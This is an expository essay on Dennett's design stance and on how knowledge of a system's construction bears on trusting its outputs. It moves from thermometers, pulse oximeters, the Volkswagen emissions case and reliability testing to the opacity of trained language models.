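# The design stance and trust in the outputs of AI systems

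## Dennett's three stances and the question of trusting an output

The design stance is a way of predicting what a thing will do from its function and construction, assuming it works as designed. A driver who presses the brake pedal and expects the car to slow takes the design stance towards the car. So does a nurse who reads a temperature off a thermometer. Neither needs to know the physics of brake fluid or of the sensor. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) introduced the design stance as one of three strategies for predicting behaviour. People often reason this way when they rely on machines, believing what an instrument shows partly because somebody built it to show the right thing.

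That reasoning is harder to apply to large AI systems. Engineers write the program that trains such a system, but the training sets the billions of numbers its answers depend on. A person deciding whether to believe an answer may know a lot about what the makers wanted and how they pursued it, yet not know whether the finished system works that way. Philosophers and AI researchers have not settled how far such knowledge can make it reasonable to believe an output.

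### The three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. One way is to learn the program and follow its instructions by hand. This is the design stance, and the prediction will come true as long as the computer runs "without breakdown". A design, in Dennett's sense, divides a thing into parts that each have a job, and the predictor assumes that each part does its job. The parts can be routines that propose strategies and test their consequences, circuits that multiply and divide, or single transistors. The same stance lets us predict that a typewriter bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin, and that heavy pruning will make a shrub grow denser foliage. Nobody designed the shrub, so "design" here means an arrangement of working parts, with or without a designer.

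Someone taking the physical stance predicts what an object will do from its actual state and the laws of nature. This assumes nothing about the object's function, so only the physical stance can be used to predict a malfunction. Such predictions can take a great deal of calculation. One could in principle trace the flow of energy through the chess computer until it printed a move, but Dennett calls this "a pointless and herculean labor". In practice, people reserve the physical stance for breakdowns with an obvious cause, as when they predict that a machine will do nothing because nobody has plugged it in.

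In *True Believers*, an essay later included in his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett (1981) shows how much effort the design stance saves. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at its exterior, without knowing whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight. In a set of notes titled *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1990) retells the example with a traveller who sets the clock in a motel room and wakes to it without ever attending to how it keeps time. But if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the traveller can no longer predict its behaviour from its design and has to use physics instead.

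A traveller who trusts the clock after a glance assumes both that it has the design they suppose (the hand that looks like the alarm hand really is the alarm hand) and that this particular clock is in working order. Either assumption can be false while the other is true. The traveller could oversleep because they misread the dial of a working clock, or because they read it correctly but the battery was flat. Studying the manual can correct the first mistake but won't reveal a flat battery.

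By 1971, Dennett thought, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent did better to work out the best move and expect the program to make it. This is the intentional stance, in which the predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation, and expects it to do what serves those goals. Whether describing a system this way explains its behaviour or only helps to predict it is disputed. The opponent doesn't need to know anything about how the program works. But the strategy adds a risk, because it assumes that the program is well designed as well as in working order. A mistake by the programmers defeats the prediction even if every part works as they intended. The predictions are also imprecise. Dennett estimates that in a typical position the strategy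 narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen with some merit.

Dennett treats the choice among stances as practical, and the same person can switch between them. Someone might take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when redesigning it, and the physical stance when repairing it.

### From predicting a device to believing it

A person deciding whether to believe an answer on the screen is in none of those three roles, because the output has already arrived and she does not need to predict it. Suppose that a pocket calculator shows 1,743,754 as the product of 4,817 and 362. The user could not have predicted that figure, but she can predict, from what calculators are for and how manufacturers build them, that whatever figure appears will be the product. The design stance can therefore support trust in an output, because good grounds for predicting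 that a device will be right on this occasion are also good grounds for believing what it shows.

Predicting what a system will output is different from predicting that the output will be correct, and a person can do either without the other. For example, anyone can predict that a horoscope program will promise good fortune, but being able to predict the promise is no reason to believe it. This distinction limits what follows from a common argument about AI. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Bridewell (2022) contrasts a toaster, which anyone can operate if they know its function, with general-purpose machines whose functions and rules will become too complex to anticipate or learn. He argues that the design stance becomes "unmanageable for everyday interactions" with these machines. His example is the Go champion Lee Sedol, who could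 not predict the moves of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, from its implementation and had to ask what a rational opponent would play. The argument is persuasive about predicting what a machine will do next, but it leaves open whether knowing how a machine was made can help someone who, like the calculator's user, already has an answer and needs to judge it.

A belief held on good grounds is justified, meaning that it is reasonable to hold whether or not it is true. A traveller who trusts a reliable alarm clock on the one night it fails has a justified belief that is false. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock has a belief that is true by luck.

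Philosophers give two main accounts of what justifies a belief. On the first, the believer must have reasons she could state, such as that a known manufacturer built this calculator to do arithmetic, that it has given right answers before, and that the display is not flickering. The second, reliabilism, requires only that the process behind the belief usually produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can show that it does. A child who copies sums from a good calculator and has never wondered how it works has justified beliefs according to reliabilism, but perhaps not according to the first account.

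Users of AI systems often meet the standard of one account but not the other. Somebody who believes a chatbot's answer may be using a highly reliable process without any idea that it is reliable, while an auditor may have many reasons for believing a system that is in fact often wrong. If justification requires reasons, information about a system's design helps only the people who have it. For a reliabilist, the design justifies belief by making the process reliable, and information about the design is evidence that the process is reliable. Some philosophers have developed this idea for computers under the name of computational reliabilism. Reliabilism has its own difficulty, because whether a process is "usually" right depends on which cases are counted. The reference class is the group of cases whose error rate is taken to apply to the case at hand. A chatbot's error rate over all the questions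 people ask it may be a poor guide to its answer about an obscure medieval treaty.

Trust here means relying on an output without checking it independently. Some philosophers reserve the word for people and speak only of relying on machines, because a friend who breaks a promise betrays someone, while a clock that fails to ring does not. The broader use here does not imply that the machine has goodwill.

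On this definition, some impressive uses of AI involve no trust at all. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes mathematicians who suspected a connection between the geometry of knots and their algebraic properties. They trained a neural network to predict one algebraic quantity, a knot's signature, from its geometric measurements. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, so some connection very probably existed. The mathematicians then measured which geometric quantities most affected the network's accuracy, found three, and used them to frame a conjecture. The network helped them decide where to look, but only a proof could justify the conjecture, so the network's output could have been quite wrong without putting a false theorem into mathematics.

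In other cases, people treat the output itself as the finding, as with predicted protein structures, or act on it directly, as in a medical diagnosis. Duede argues that a good score on test data then raises confidence but typically falls short of the standard of justification in most disciplines. He adds in a footnote that nobody had yet established any other grounds for thinking such outputs reliable, apart from an account of the network's internal logic. Knowledge of how and for what purpose people made the network is an obvious candidate for such grounds. Judging whether it provides them requires knowing roughly how such networks are made.

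### How a large language model is made

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. Its makers first choose an architecture, which specifies how many layers of calculation the network has and how numbers pass from one layer to the next. Most current models use an architecture called the transformer, in which the calculation at each point in a text can draw on information from earlier points. The architecture leaves open the values of the weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. The weights start out random.

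Pretraining gives the network's weights useful values. The makers collect an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program compares this with the token that actually came next. If the network gave the true token the probability p, the penalty, or loss, is −log p. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, so the loss is much larger when the network thought the true token unlikely. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This repeats over a vast number of tokens. No engineer chooses the value of a particular weight or writes in a rule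 of grammar or a date from history. Duede describes training of this general kind as an automated search for a function that approximates whatever produced the data. Success on examples held back from training, if they come from the same source, is then a reason to expect success on more examples like them.

A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. To turn the model into an assistant, its makers train it further on sample conversations that show the kind of answer they want. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and each one is scored by human raters, another model or an automatic check of a sum or a piece of code. The training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers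 more likely. After that, the makers stop changing the weights and put the model into service.

The remark that a chatbot is "just a text predictor" is therefore less informative than it sounds. A forum essay, *Making the “stance” explicit*, treats it as a claim from the design stance. The remark is correct about what pretraining is for, but it leaves out the further training of chat models, and the word "just" implies that no other way of understanding the system is worth trying. The essay finds a similar mistake in the claim that systems "want" reward because their makers trained them with it. The objective engineers used is a fact about how they made the network, and someone still has to find out what the network came to compute as a result.

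### Opacity

The difficulty of finding it out is called opacity. The standard definition comes from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process opaque to a person who does not know all the elements of it that matter to what one may conclude from it. The process is essentially opaque to a person who could not know all those elements because of the kind of creature they are.

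Opacity is thus relative to a person. The motel clock is opaque to the traveller but not to a clockmaker. Opacity is also very common, and much older than computers. Crooked Timber (2026), a blog by academics, points out that people cannot see into many of their own brain processes, though they can still keep track of the inputs and outputs. People still rely on their memories, so opacity alone cannot make reliance unreasonable. The traveller's ignorance does little harm because somebody else understands the clock, but even the makers of a trained network are in something like the traveller's position.

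As Duede says, every weight in a network is open to inspection, and a computer can repeat the whole calculation, but people lack an interpretation of what the parts contribute to the output. Dennett remarked in passing in 1971 that not every diagram is a design, since a diagram may carry no information about the functions of the elements it depicts. A complete printout of a model's weights is a diagram of that kind. Duede goes further and holds that it is impossible to know which algorithm a deep network has learned. This is too strong as a general claim, because researchers have worked out parts of what some networks compute, but it still holds for the whole of a large model.

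Several other conditions look like opacity but have different remedies. Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three cases. A company may keep its code and data secret, which disclosure would fix. A user may lack the training to read the code, in which case education or a hired expert would help. The third kind comes from how machine learning works at the scale at which it is useful, and it remains after both disclosure and education. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the history of the idea, criticises Burrell for never defining opacity as such but recognises this third kind as a variant of what Humphreys had described.

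Drawing on the philosopher John Zerilli, Duede distinguishes whether people can grasp a model as a whole from whether they can decipher its parts. A model's size can prevent the first without preventing the second. For example, nobody could hold in mind a statistical formula that adds up ten thousand weighted factors to predict house prices, yet each number in it has a plain meaning, such as the value of an extra bathroom. Similarly, perhaps no one has read all the code in a large hand-written program, but a programmer wrote each line to do something. A language model is at least as large as these, and its individual weights have no such meaning to look up.

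### What "design" covers

An explanation of how an alarm clock is designed will mix up what it is for, how the factory made it and how its wheels turn. This does little harm, because an engineer drew the wheels to serve the clock's purpose and the factory made them from the drawing. In a language model the three may not match, so it helps to name them separately. The stated purpose is what the makers say the system is for, including the values and trade-offs they say they built into it. The training recipe is the architecture, data, objectives and later tuning that produced the weights. The learned mechanism is the computation that the finished weights carry out. Together these make up the design information about a system. Its record of performance is separate, since anyone can compile that without knowing how the system was made.

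Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, argue that Dennett's design stance towards technical objects is two stances. One ascribes beliefs and intentions to a designer, and the other does without a designer. Reasoning from a stated purpose belongs to the first kind, and it is only as good as the makers' honesty and competence. A researcher can study a learned mechanism without considering its makers, much as a physiologist can say what a kidney does without supposing that anyone intended it. Both stances apply to the training recipe, because people chose it for reasons and its effect on the weights does not depend on those reasons.

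Suppose someone asks a chatbot what year a small bridge in a provincial town opened, and it gives a year. The makers may have published a document that tells the model to be accurate and to admit ignorance, which is some reason to think they tried to make it do so, but even if they were sincere, the year could be a guess. The model's training may give a reason to doubt the answer, if the training text hardly mentioned the bridge and the human raters tended to prefer a confident answer to an honest "unknown". An investigator who could follow the computation might find that the year came from stored information about this bridge, or that the network had estimated it from other bridges of the same type.

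The person who asked is unlikely to have all three. Makers often publish the purpose. They know the recipe but may release only part of it, and nobody yet fully understands the mechanism of a large model.

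## How construction justifies trust in cars and instruments

An electronic fever thermometer is a simple example of how knowing a device's construction supports belief in what it displays. Suppose one shows 38.3 °C. The reasons to believe that reading come from knowing what the thermometer is for, how its parts behave, work together, and fail, what conditions it was designed for, whether the factory built this particular one correctly, and how it compared with a better thermometer.

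### Building the case for a reading

A thermometer's specified function determines what its reading means. The specification might require it to show the temperature at its tip to within 0.1 °C. Without a specification, the user can't tell whether 38.3 °C is the temperature at the tip or an estimate of the temperature deep in the body, and nobody can judge whether the reading is correct.

The tip of the new thermometer contains a thermistor, a bead of material whose electrical resistance falls as it warms. Engineers have measured this kind of bead's behavior many times, so evidence from every earlier device that used one also applies to this one. Its resistance might be 6,000 ohms at 37 °C and drop by about 250 ohms for each further degree.

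The designer can then use the rules of circuits to work out how the whole thermometer behaves. If the designer puts the thermistor in series with a fixed resistor of 6,000 ohms and applies 3 volts, the voltage across the thermistor at 37 °C is 3 × 6,000/12,000, or 1.5 volts. At 38.3 °C it is about 1.46 volts. A chip turns the voltage into digits. The same calculation works for every temperature in between, including those at which nobody has tested the thermometer. The ability to predict untested cases is a large part of what design knowledge adds to a list of past successes.

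A user who knows how the parts fail can judge how much a normal-looking reading proves. A broken wire has an enormous resistance, which corresponds to an implausibly low temperature, so the chip can show an error message instead. A corroded joint that adds 250 ohms is worse, because the reading is about a degree too low but looks normal. Designers who have predicted this fault can guard against it. A badly handled failure can kill people, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

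The operating range is the set of conditions under which all this holds. For the thermometer it might be 32 to 42 °C, so a cook who dips it in hot oil is using it outside its range. Engineers use the range to address the reference class problem, which is how to decide which past successes bear on the present case. In *Trust in engineering*, the philosopher Philip Nickel describes a bridge at Quebec that collapsed during construction in 1907, killing dozens of workers. The consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had extended cantilever construction beyond its earlier scope without sufficient testing.

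The argument so far applies to a type of thermometer. A factory inspection extends it to the user's own thermometer by confirming that this unit has the right resistor and a sound joint. A technician then calibrates the thermometer in a water bath beside a more accurate one. If the bath is at 37.0 °C and the display shows 37.2, the chip subtracts 0.2 from then on. Calibration can catch errors that nobody thought of, because it compares the reading with the actual temperature and doesn't depend on the designers' theory being complete. But it covers only the temperatures in the bath and the thermometer's condition that day. Judging whether the correction still holds at 39 °C, or a year later, again requires knowledge of the parts.

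If all of these premises are true, the reading is right to within its stated tolerance. The chance that at least one is false is no greater than the sum of their separate chances of being false, whether or not the failures are connected. If each of seven premises has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being false, the chance that any is false is at most seven in a thousand. One weak premise can spoil the case, as when a well-wired thermometer is wrongly placed in hot oil.

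### The pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. Haemoglobin is the protein in red blood cells that transports oxygen. A laboratory can measure saturation directly in a sample of arterial blood, but the oximeter needs no needle and gives continuous readings.

The device works because blood changes colour. Two small lamps shine through the finger, typically a red one with a wavelength of about 660 nanometres and an infrared one at about 940. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs far more of the red light than haemoglobin with oxygen does. In the infrared, the form with oxygen absorbs somewhat more. Skin, bone and the blood in the veins absorb light too, but they do so almost steadily, whereas each heartbeat pushes a little extra arterial blood into the finger and briefly dims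 the light. For each colour, the device divides the size of the dip by the steady level. It then divides the red result by the infrared one to get the absorption ratio, R:

R = (red dip ÷ steady red) ÷ (infrared dip ÷ steady infrared)

If the red light dips by 10 units from a level of 1,000 and the infrared by 20 units from the same level, R is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5.

Pulse oximeter manufacturers cannot calculate oxygen saturation from R accurately enough for medicine using physics alone, because light scatters in the finger and the two colours take different paths through it. They find the relation by experiment instead. Healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers record R and measure the saturation of arterial blood samples, and the manufacturer fits a curve to the paired values. A common textbook approximation is 110 − 25R, which gives a saturation of 97.5 per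 cent for an R of 0.5 and 85 per cent for an R of 1. Volunteers cannot safely go much below 70 per cent, so lower readings are extrapolations.

On the simplest version of this theory, skin colour should make no difference. If pigment in the skin blocks half of the red light, the steady level falls from 1,000 to 500 and the dip from 10 to 5, so the quotient is still 0.01. But the cancellation is exact only if each lamp emits a single wavelength, and ordinary lamps of this kind emit a band. Melanin, the skin's pigment, absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the band more strongly, so the red light that reaches the blood is shifted towards the longer ones. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs those less, so R comes out too small and the saturation too high. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry*, a review of the technology, describes a simulation by Bierman and colleagues in which the width of the band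 affected the size of the bias. A simulation can't establish that this is the main cause in patients, but the error from this mechanism would be in the dangerous direction, making a patient short of oxygen appear to have enough.

Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, summarising a commentary in *JAMA*, dates the first reports of pulse oximeters performing poorly on darker skin to nearly 40 years ago. According to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's device, Bickler and colleagues found in 2005 that some oximeters overestimated oxygen saturation in healthy dark-skinned volunteers, and later found that the error was greatest when true saturation was below 80 per cent. A hospital could not tell from these findings how often the error would hide a dangerous shortage of oxygen in its own patients.

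Sjoding and colleagues (2020) estimated how often that happened by comparing oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements in the hospital records of patients who had both. They counted cases of occult hypoxaemia, which *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* defines as a true saturation below 88 per cent while the oximeter shows more than 92. That paper gives the study's size as 10,000 patients in several centres. In two large cohorts, occult hypoxaemia was nearly three times as frequent in Black patients as in White patients.

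Later studies mostly found a difference in the same direction, though often a smaller one. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* reports that Henry and colleagues studied 26,603 patients in intensive care and found occult hypoxaemia in 6.2 per cent of Black patients and 3.6 per cent of White patients. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* compared 9,023 pairs of measurements from 1,061 children, taken a median of four minutes apart, and found rates of 9.6 and 5.8 per cent. The patients at risk are those with large errors, which a small average error can hide. In a study of surgical patients by Burnett and colleagues, the mean error was +0.6 percentage points for Black patients and −0.2 for White patients, but the errors for Black patients were much more scattered, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points against 6.3.

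These studies of records have weaknesses. Many use patients' self-reported race as a rough stand-in for skin pigment. According to the Masimo study, Sjoding and others pooled devices from several manufacturers, which makes it impossible to say which models were at fault. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concluded that the disparity is likely real but that the evidence was insufficient for firm conclusions about unequal harm to patients.

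The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical oximeters before they go on sale. In 2013 it tried to encourage safe performance for all skin colours through controlled laboratory tests. It first warned about the accuracy problem in 2021, as the trade publication MedTech Dive reported. In January 2025 it issued new draft recommendations, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The draft recommends that manufacturers provide laboratory studies in which volunteers' oxygen levels are lowered, data from ordinary use, and more participants, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Researchers would grade participants' skin by eye on the Monk Skin Tone scale and also measure it objectively. The FDA expects that some models already on sale will meet the new criteria without significant modification. In April 2026 the document was still marked as a draft and "Not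 for implementation" on the FDA's website, and even a final version would not bind manufacturers.

The error and its likely direction were foreseeable from the physics. Its size depends on the lamps in a particular model, the volunteers used to calibrate it and the condition of real patients, so measuring that size took data on patients. An engineer could not tell from those data alone what to change, but the simulation suggests a lamp with a narrower band.

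### The Volkswagen emissions case

Nobody built the oximeter to mislead, but in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on the official emissions tests that its diesel cars had passed for years. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Regulators test a car on rollers in a laboratory, where it follows a published schedule of speeds. The standard US city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Publishing the schedule lets any laboratory repeat the test fairly, but it also lets a manufacturer calculate how far a car will have travelled at any moment of the test. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, examined the software in Volkswagen's engine computers, which Bosch had supplied, and reconstructed how the company used this knowledge.

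When the engine started, the program checked the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil and the pressure of the air. If all were within set limits, as they usually were, the engine ran in a clean mode. The program then tracked the time and the distance driven and compared them with as many as seven pairs of stored curves. Each pair gave the minimum and maximum distance that a car following one test schedule could have covered by that time. Once the car's distance fell outside every pair's range, the car could not be on a known test, so the program switched to different engine settings. The check did not need to be precise, because mistaking a road trip for a test only kept the car in clean mode for longer.

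One of the altered settings controlled how much exhaust gas the engine took back in. Recirculating more of it reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the filter. A complaint by New York's attorney general alleged that in normal use the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles, when the standard required 120,000.

Contag and colleagues wrote a program to search for the same mechanism in 926 versions of the engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406. They had obtained Bosch's technical documents from car-tuning websites and could not be certain they were authentic, but they confirmed the key parts matched the code. They also found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X. It made the car clean out its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, which was longer than the European test of the time, at about 20 minutes.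 Fiat Chrysler had stated that its diesel vehicles had no mechanism for detecting a test.

The test results were accurate measurements of the cars in clean mode. More tests on the same schedule would have given the same result, because following the schedule kept the cars in that mode. Measuring emissions on the road can reveal a gap between test and road emissions, and road data led European authorities to investigate Fiat Chrysler. Investigators could explain the gap and identify other models likely to have it only because they read the program itself. Anyone relying on the manufacturer's account of the cars' design would have reached the same wrong conclusion as the regulators.

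### Why testing cannot show that failures are very rare

Even a perfectly representative test cannot rule out a low failure rate. If a device fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open is usually taken to be the p for which this chance is 5 per cent, called the 95 per cent upper bound. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a value of p very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

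After 300 successes in a row, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent. That may be enough for a device whose failures do little harm, but for cars this kind of testing soon becomes impractical, as Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. In practice there would be deaths, and estimating their rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

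A hundred cars is a small fleet. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts the calculation but points out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The larger fleet shortens the 400 years but doesn't solve the problem. Kalra and Paddock were asking what anyone could demonstrate before the cars went on sale, and putting 100,000 of them on public roads would already expose the public to the risk being measured.

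Critical systems in airliners must be much more reliable. A commonly quoted requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this still leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this reliability would take three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for a single machine. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made a similar calculation at NASA for a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

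Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who starts with no idea how reliable a program is, and then watches it run for t hours without failing, should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. If she can test the program for only a thousand hours, but needs to believe that it is more likely than not to last a million, she must have had good reason to believe nearly that much before the test began.

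In conventional engineering, the way a product is built gives reasons to trust it. Designers use methods based on well-tested theory, keep the design simple and change as little as possible from one trusted model to the next. They also build things stronger than necessary. A cable that holds twice the working load will hold the working load, so a short, harsh test can replace a long, gentle one. Kalra and Paddock note that manufacturers test curtain air bags similarly, measuring how fast they inflate and how much they hold at various temperatures before putting them through laboratory crashes. Such tests are possible because the parts are fairly simple and engineers can define the conditions the parts will meet.

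Construction gives less reason to trust software. A cable weakens gradually as the load grows, but a program can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next because of an odd combination of events. Littlewood and Strigini see no general equivalent of load for a program, and so no dependable way to build in a safety margin. A good record with similar products helps only a little. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and we began with no opinion about it, the probability that the eleventh will succeed is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92 per cent. Even that assumes the new system is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

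Reasoning from construction can also rest on an assumption that nobody can check. Engineers often guard against failure by duplicating parts. Suppose three computers each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them will fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli think independence is a reasonable assumption for hardware that wears out, but it is not reasonable for design mistakes, even if separate teams write the programs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and far more of their errors coincided than independence would predict. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody. And if the true rate of joint failure were once in ten million hours, more than three times the calculated rate, testers would need over a thousand years to have a reasonable chance of noticing.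 Engineers need evidence from the design when failures must be this rare, but that evidence does not give them a measured failure rate. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept less demanding targets or give up proving by experiment that they have met them.

### Drivers who know no engineering

One objection is that hardly anyone reasons this way. Most drivers could not say how a brake works. They seem to trust their brakes because the brakes have always worked.

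Drivers' own experience can't justify as much confidence as they have in their brakes. A driver who has braked 50 times a day for ten years without a failure has about 182,500 successes. By the 3/n rule, that record alone is compatible with a failure rate of about one in 61,000, which for her would mean a failure about every three years, a risk no driver would accept. The combined record of millions of other drivers is far stronger, but it is evidence about her car only if their brakes are relevantly like hers. The brakes are alike because they share a design and somebody checked that the factory followed it.

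The driver doesn't need to know any of this herself. Nickel describes trust in engineering as indirect, because the driver deals with the car and not with the engineers who made it. He adds that over the last century responsibility has spread from engineers to companies, auditors and the state, so people blamed Volkswagen and government overseers for the emissions scandal as well as, or instead of, the engineering profession. Fraade-Blanar writes in *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* that decades of mature technology and national safety standards give conventional cars a common, if imperfect, floor for safety.

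On a reliabilist view, the driver's belief that the car will stop is justified if the engineering and the checks produce brakes that work. If justification requires reasons, she has modest ones, since she knows that people who understand brakes designed these and would be held accountable if the brakes failed. Either way, the knowledge must exist and someone accountable must have used it, though the driver relies on certifiers and others to tell her so. Volkswagen's customers were in the same position. People who understood the engines had designed them and were accountable for them, but the company was held to account only after the cars had been on the road for years.

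## Where reasoning from construction breaks down for learned systems

The case for believing the thermometer began with its specification. Suppose a tenant pastes her lease into a chatbot and asks whether she may keep a dog, and the chatbot answers that she may if the landlord agrees in writing. If she tries to make the same case for this answer, she gets stuck at the specification.

### The thermometer's case applied to a chatbot

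An engineer can state in one line what a thermometer should show at every temperature, but nobody has written down the correct reply to every question about a lease, or to everything else people ask chatbots. Developers therefore train their models on substitutes. *Desired behaviors*, an article on the ethics of machine learning, quotes a remark by Ouyang and colleagues that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Sample conversations and raters' scores bring the training closer to what the developers want, but they only give examples of it. A lawyer could check this particular answer against the lease, but an engineer could not have derived it from a specification, because none exists.

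Engineers knew how a thermistor behaves before they put one in the thermometer, but they have no such knowledge of the parts of a trained network. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) draws on Humphreys's later work to explain that people build the hardware, the software and the architecture, while the computer constructs the details of the internal representations, the patterns of numbers that stand for features of the input. In his example from psychiatry, researchers who want to predict something from brain scans can ask a psychiatrist which measurements matter, such as the thickness of the cortex, and other psychiatrists can criticise the choice. If a network builds its own measurements from the raw image, it is hard to tell whether they correspond to anything a psychiatrist would recognise.

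Nobody can work out a system's behaviour from its parts when those parts are unknown. The only general way to find out what a chatbot will answer about a lease it hasn't been tested on is to run it, which produces an answer but no reason to believe that answer. Faults are also hard to spot, because a wrong answer about the lease may read exactly like a right one.

The chatbot also has no clear operating range, because it accepts any text. Its makers may publish a list of intended uses, but the tenant can't measure how far her lease is from the ones in the training data, and a lease that looks ordinary may differ from those in the one clause that matters.

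Unlike thermometers, language models can be copied exactly, so there is no need to inspect each copy. But the product changes in other ways. Companies replace models and withdraw old ones, and they alter the surrounding software, such as the search tools and the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany the user's question. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) set out to repeat a well-known experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, but had to use different models because the original fine-tuning service for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models no longer existed. The tenant has the same difficulty if she relies on a test of last year's version.

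### Known code, unknown algorithm

A program can be hard to reason about even when its makers can read every line of it. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, explains how this can happen by separating three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that take the program from input to output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Someone can have any one of these without the others. For instance, a scientist could understand a balloon-borne telescope's algorithm and code perfectly and still not know that cosmic rays had flipped bits in its computer and spoiled last night's data.

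Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. The proof involves too many cases for a person to check, but *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that mathematicians could reasonably trust the computer run, at least until something cast doubt on it, because they understood both the algorithm and the code.

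A language model involves two algorithms, which Creel distinguishes in a footnote. One guides the learning, and the other is what the network has learned. Engineers can know the learning algorithm completely, because they wrote its code and can log each training run. But they don't know what procedure the finished network follows when it answers the tenant. It might find the clause on pets, or it might produce what leases usually say about dogs. They couldn't find out by reading the training code more carefully, because the procedure formed during training. Duede adds that the structural level is unknown too, since nobody can see how the weights carry out an algorithm that nobody has identified.

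Hand-written programs can also lose functional transparency. Creel describes climate models full of kludges, which are local patches that make the program work but have no theoretical justification. A programmer who finds a kludge can at least ask what problem it was meant to fix.

### One recipe, many models

Not knowing which algorithm a model has learned would matter less if the same training recipe always produced the same algorithm, because tests of one model would then apply to every other model from that recipe. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) checked whether it does in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained models repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which fixes the computer's random choices, such as the starting weights. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that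 do about equally well on held-out examples.

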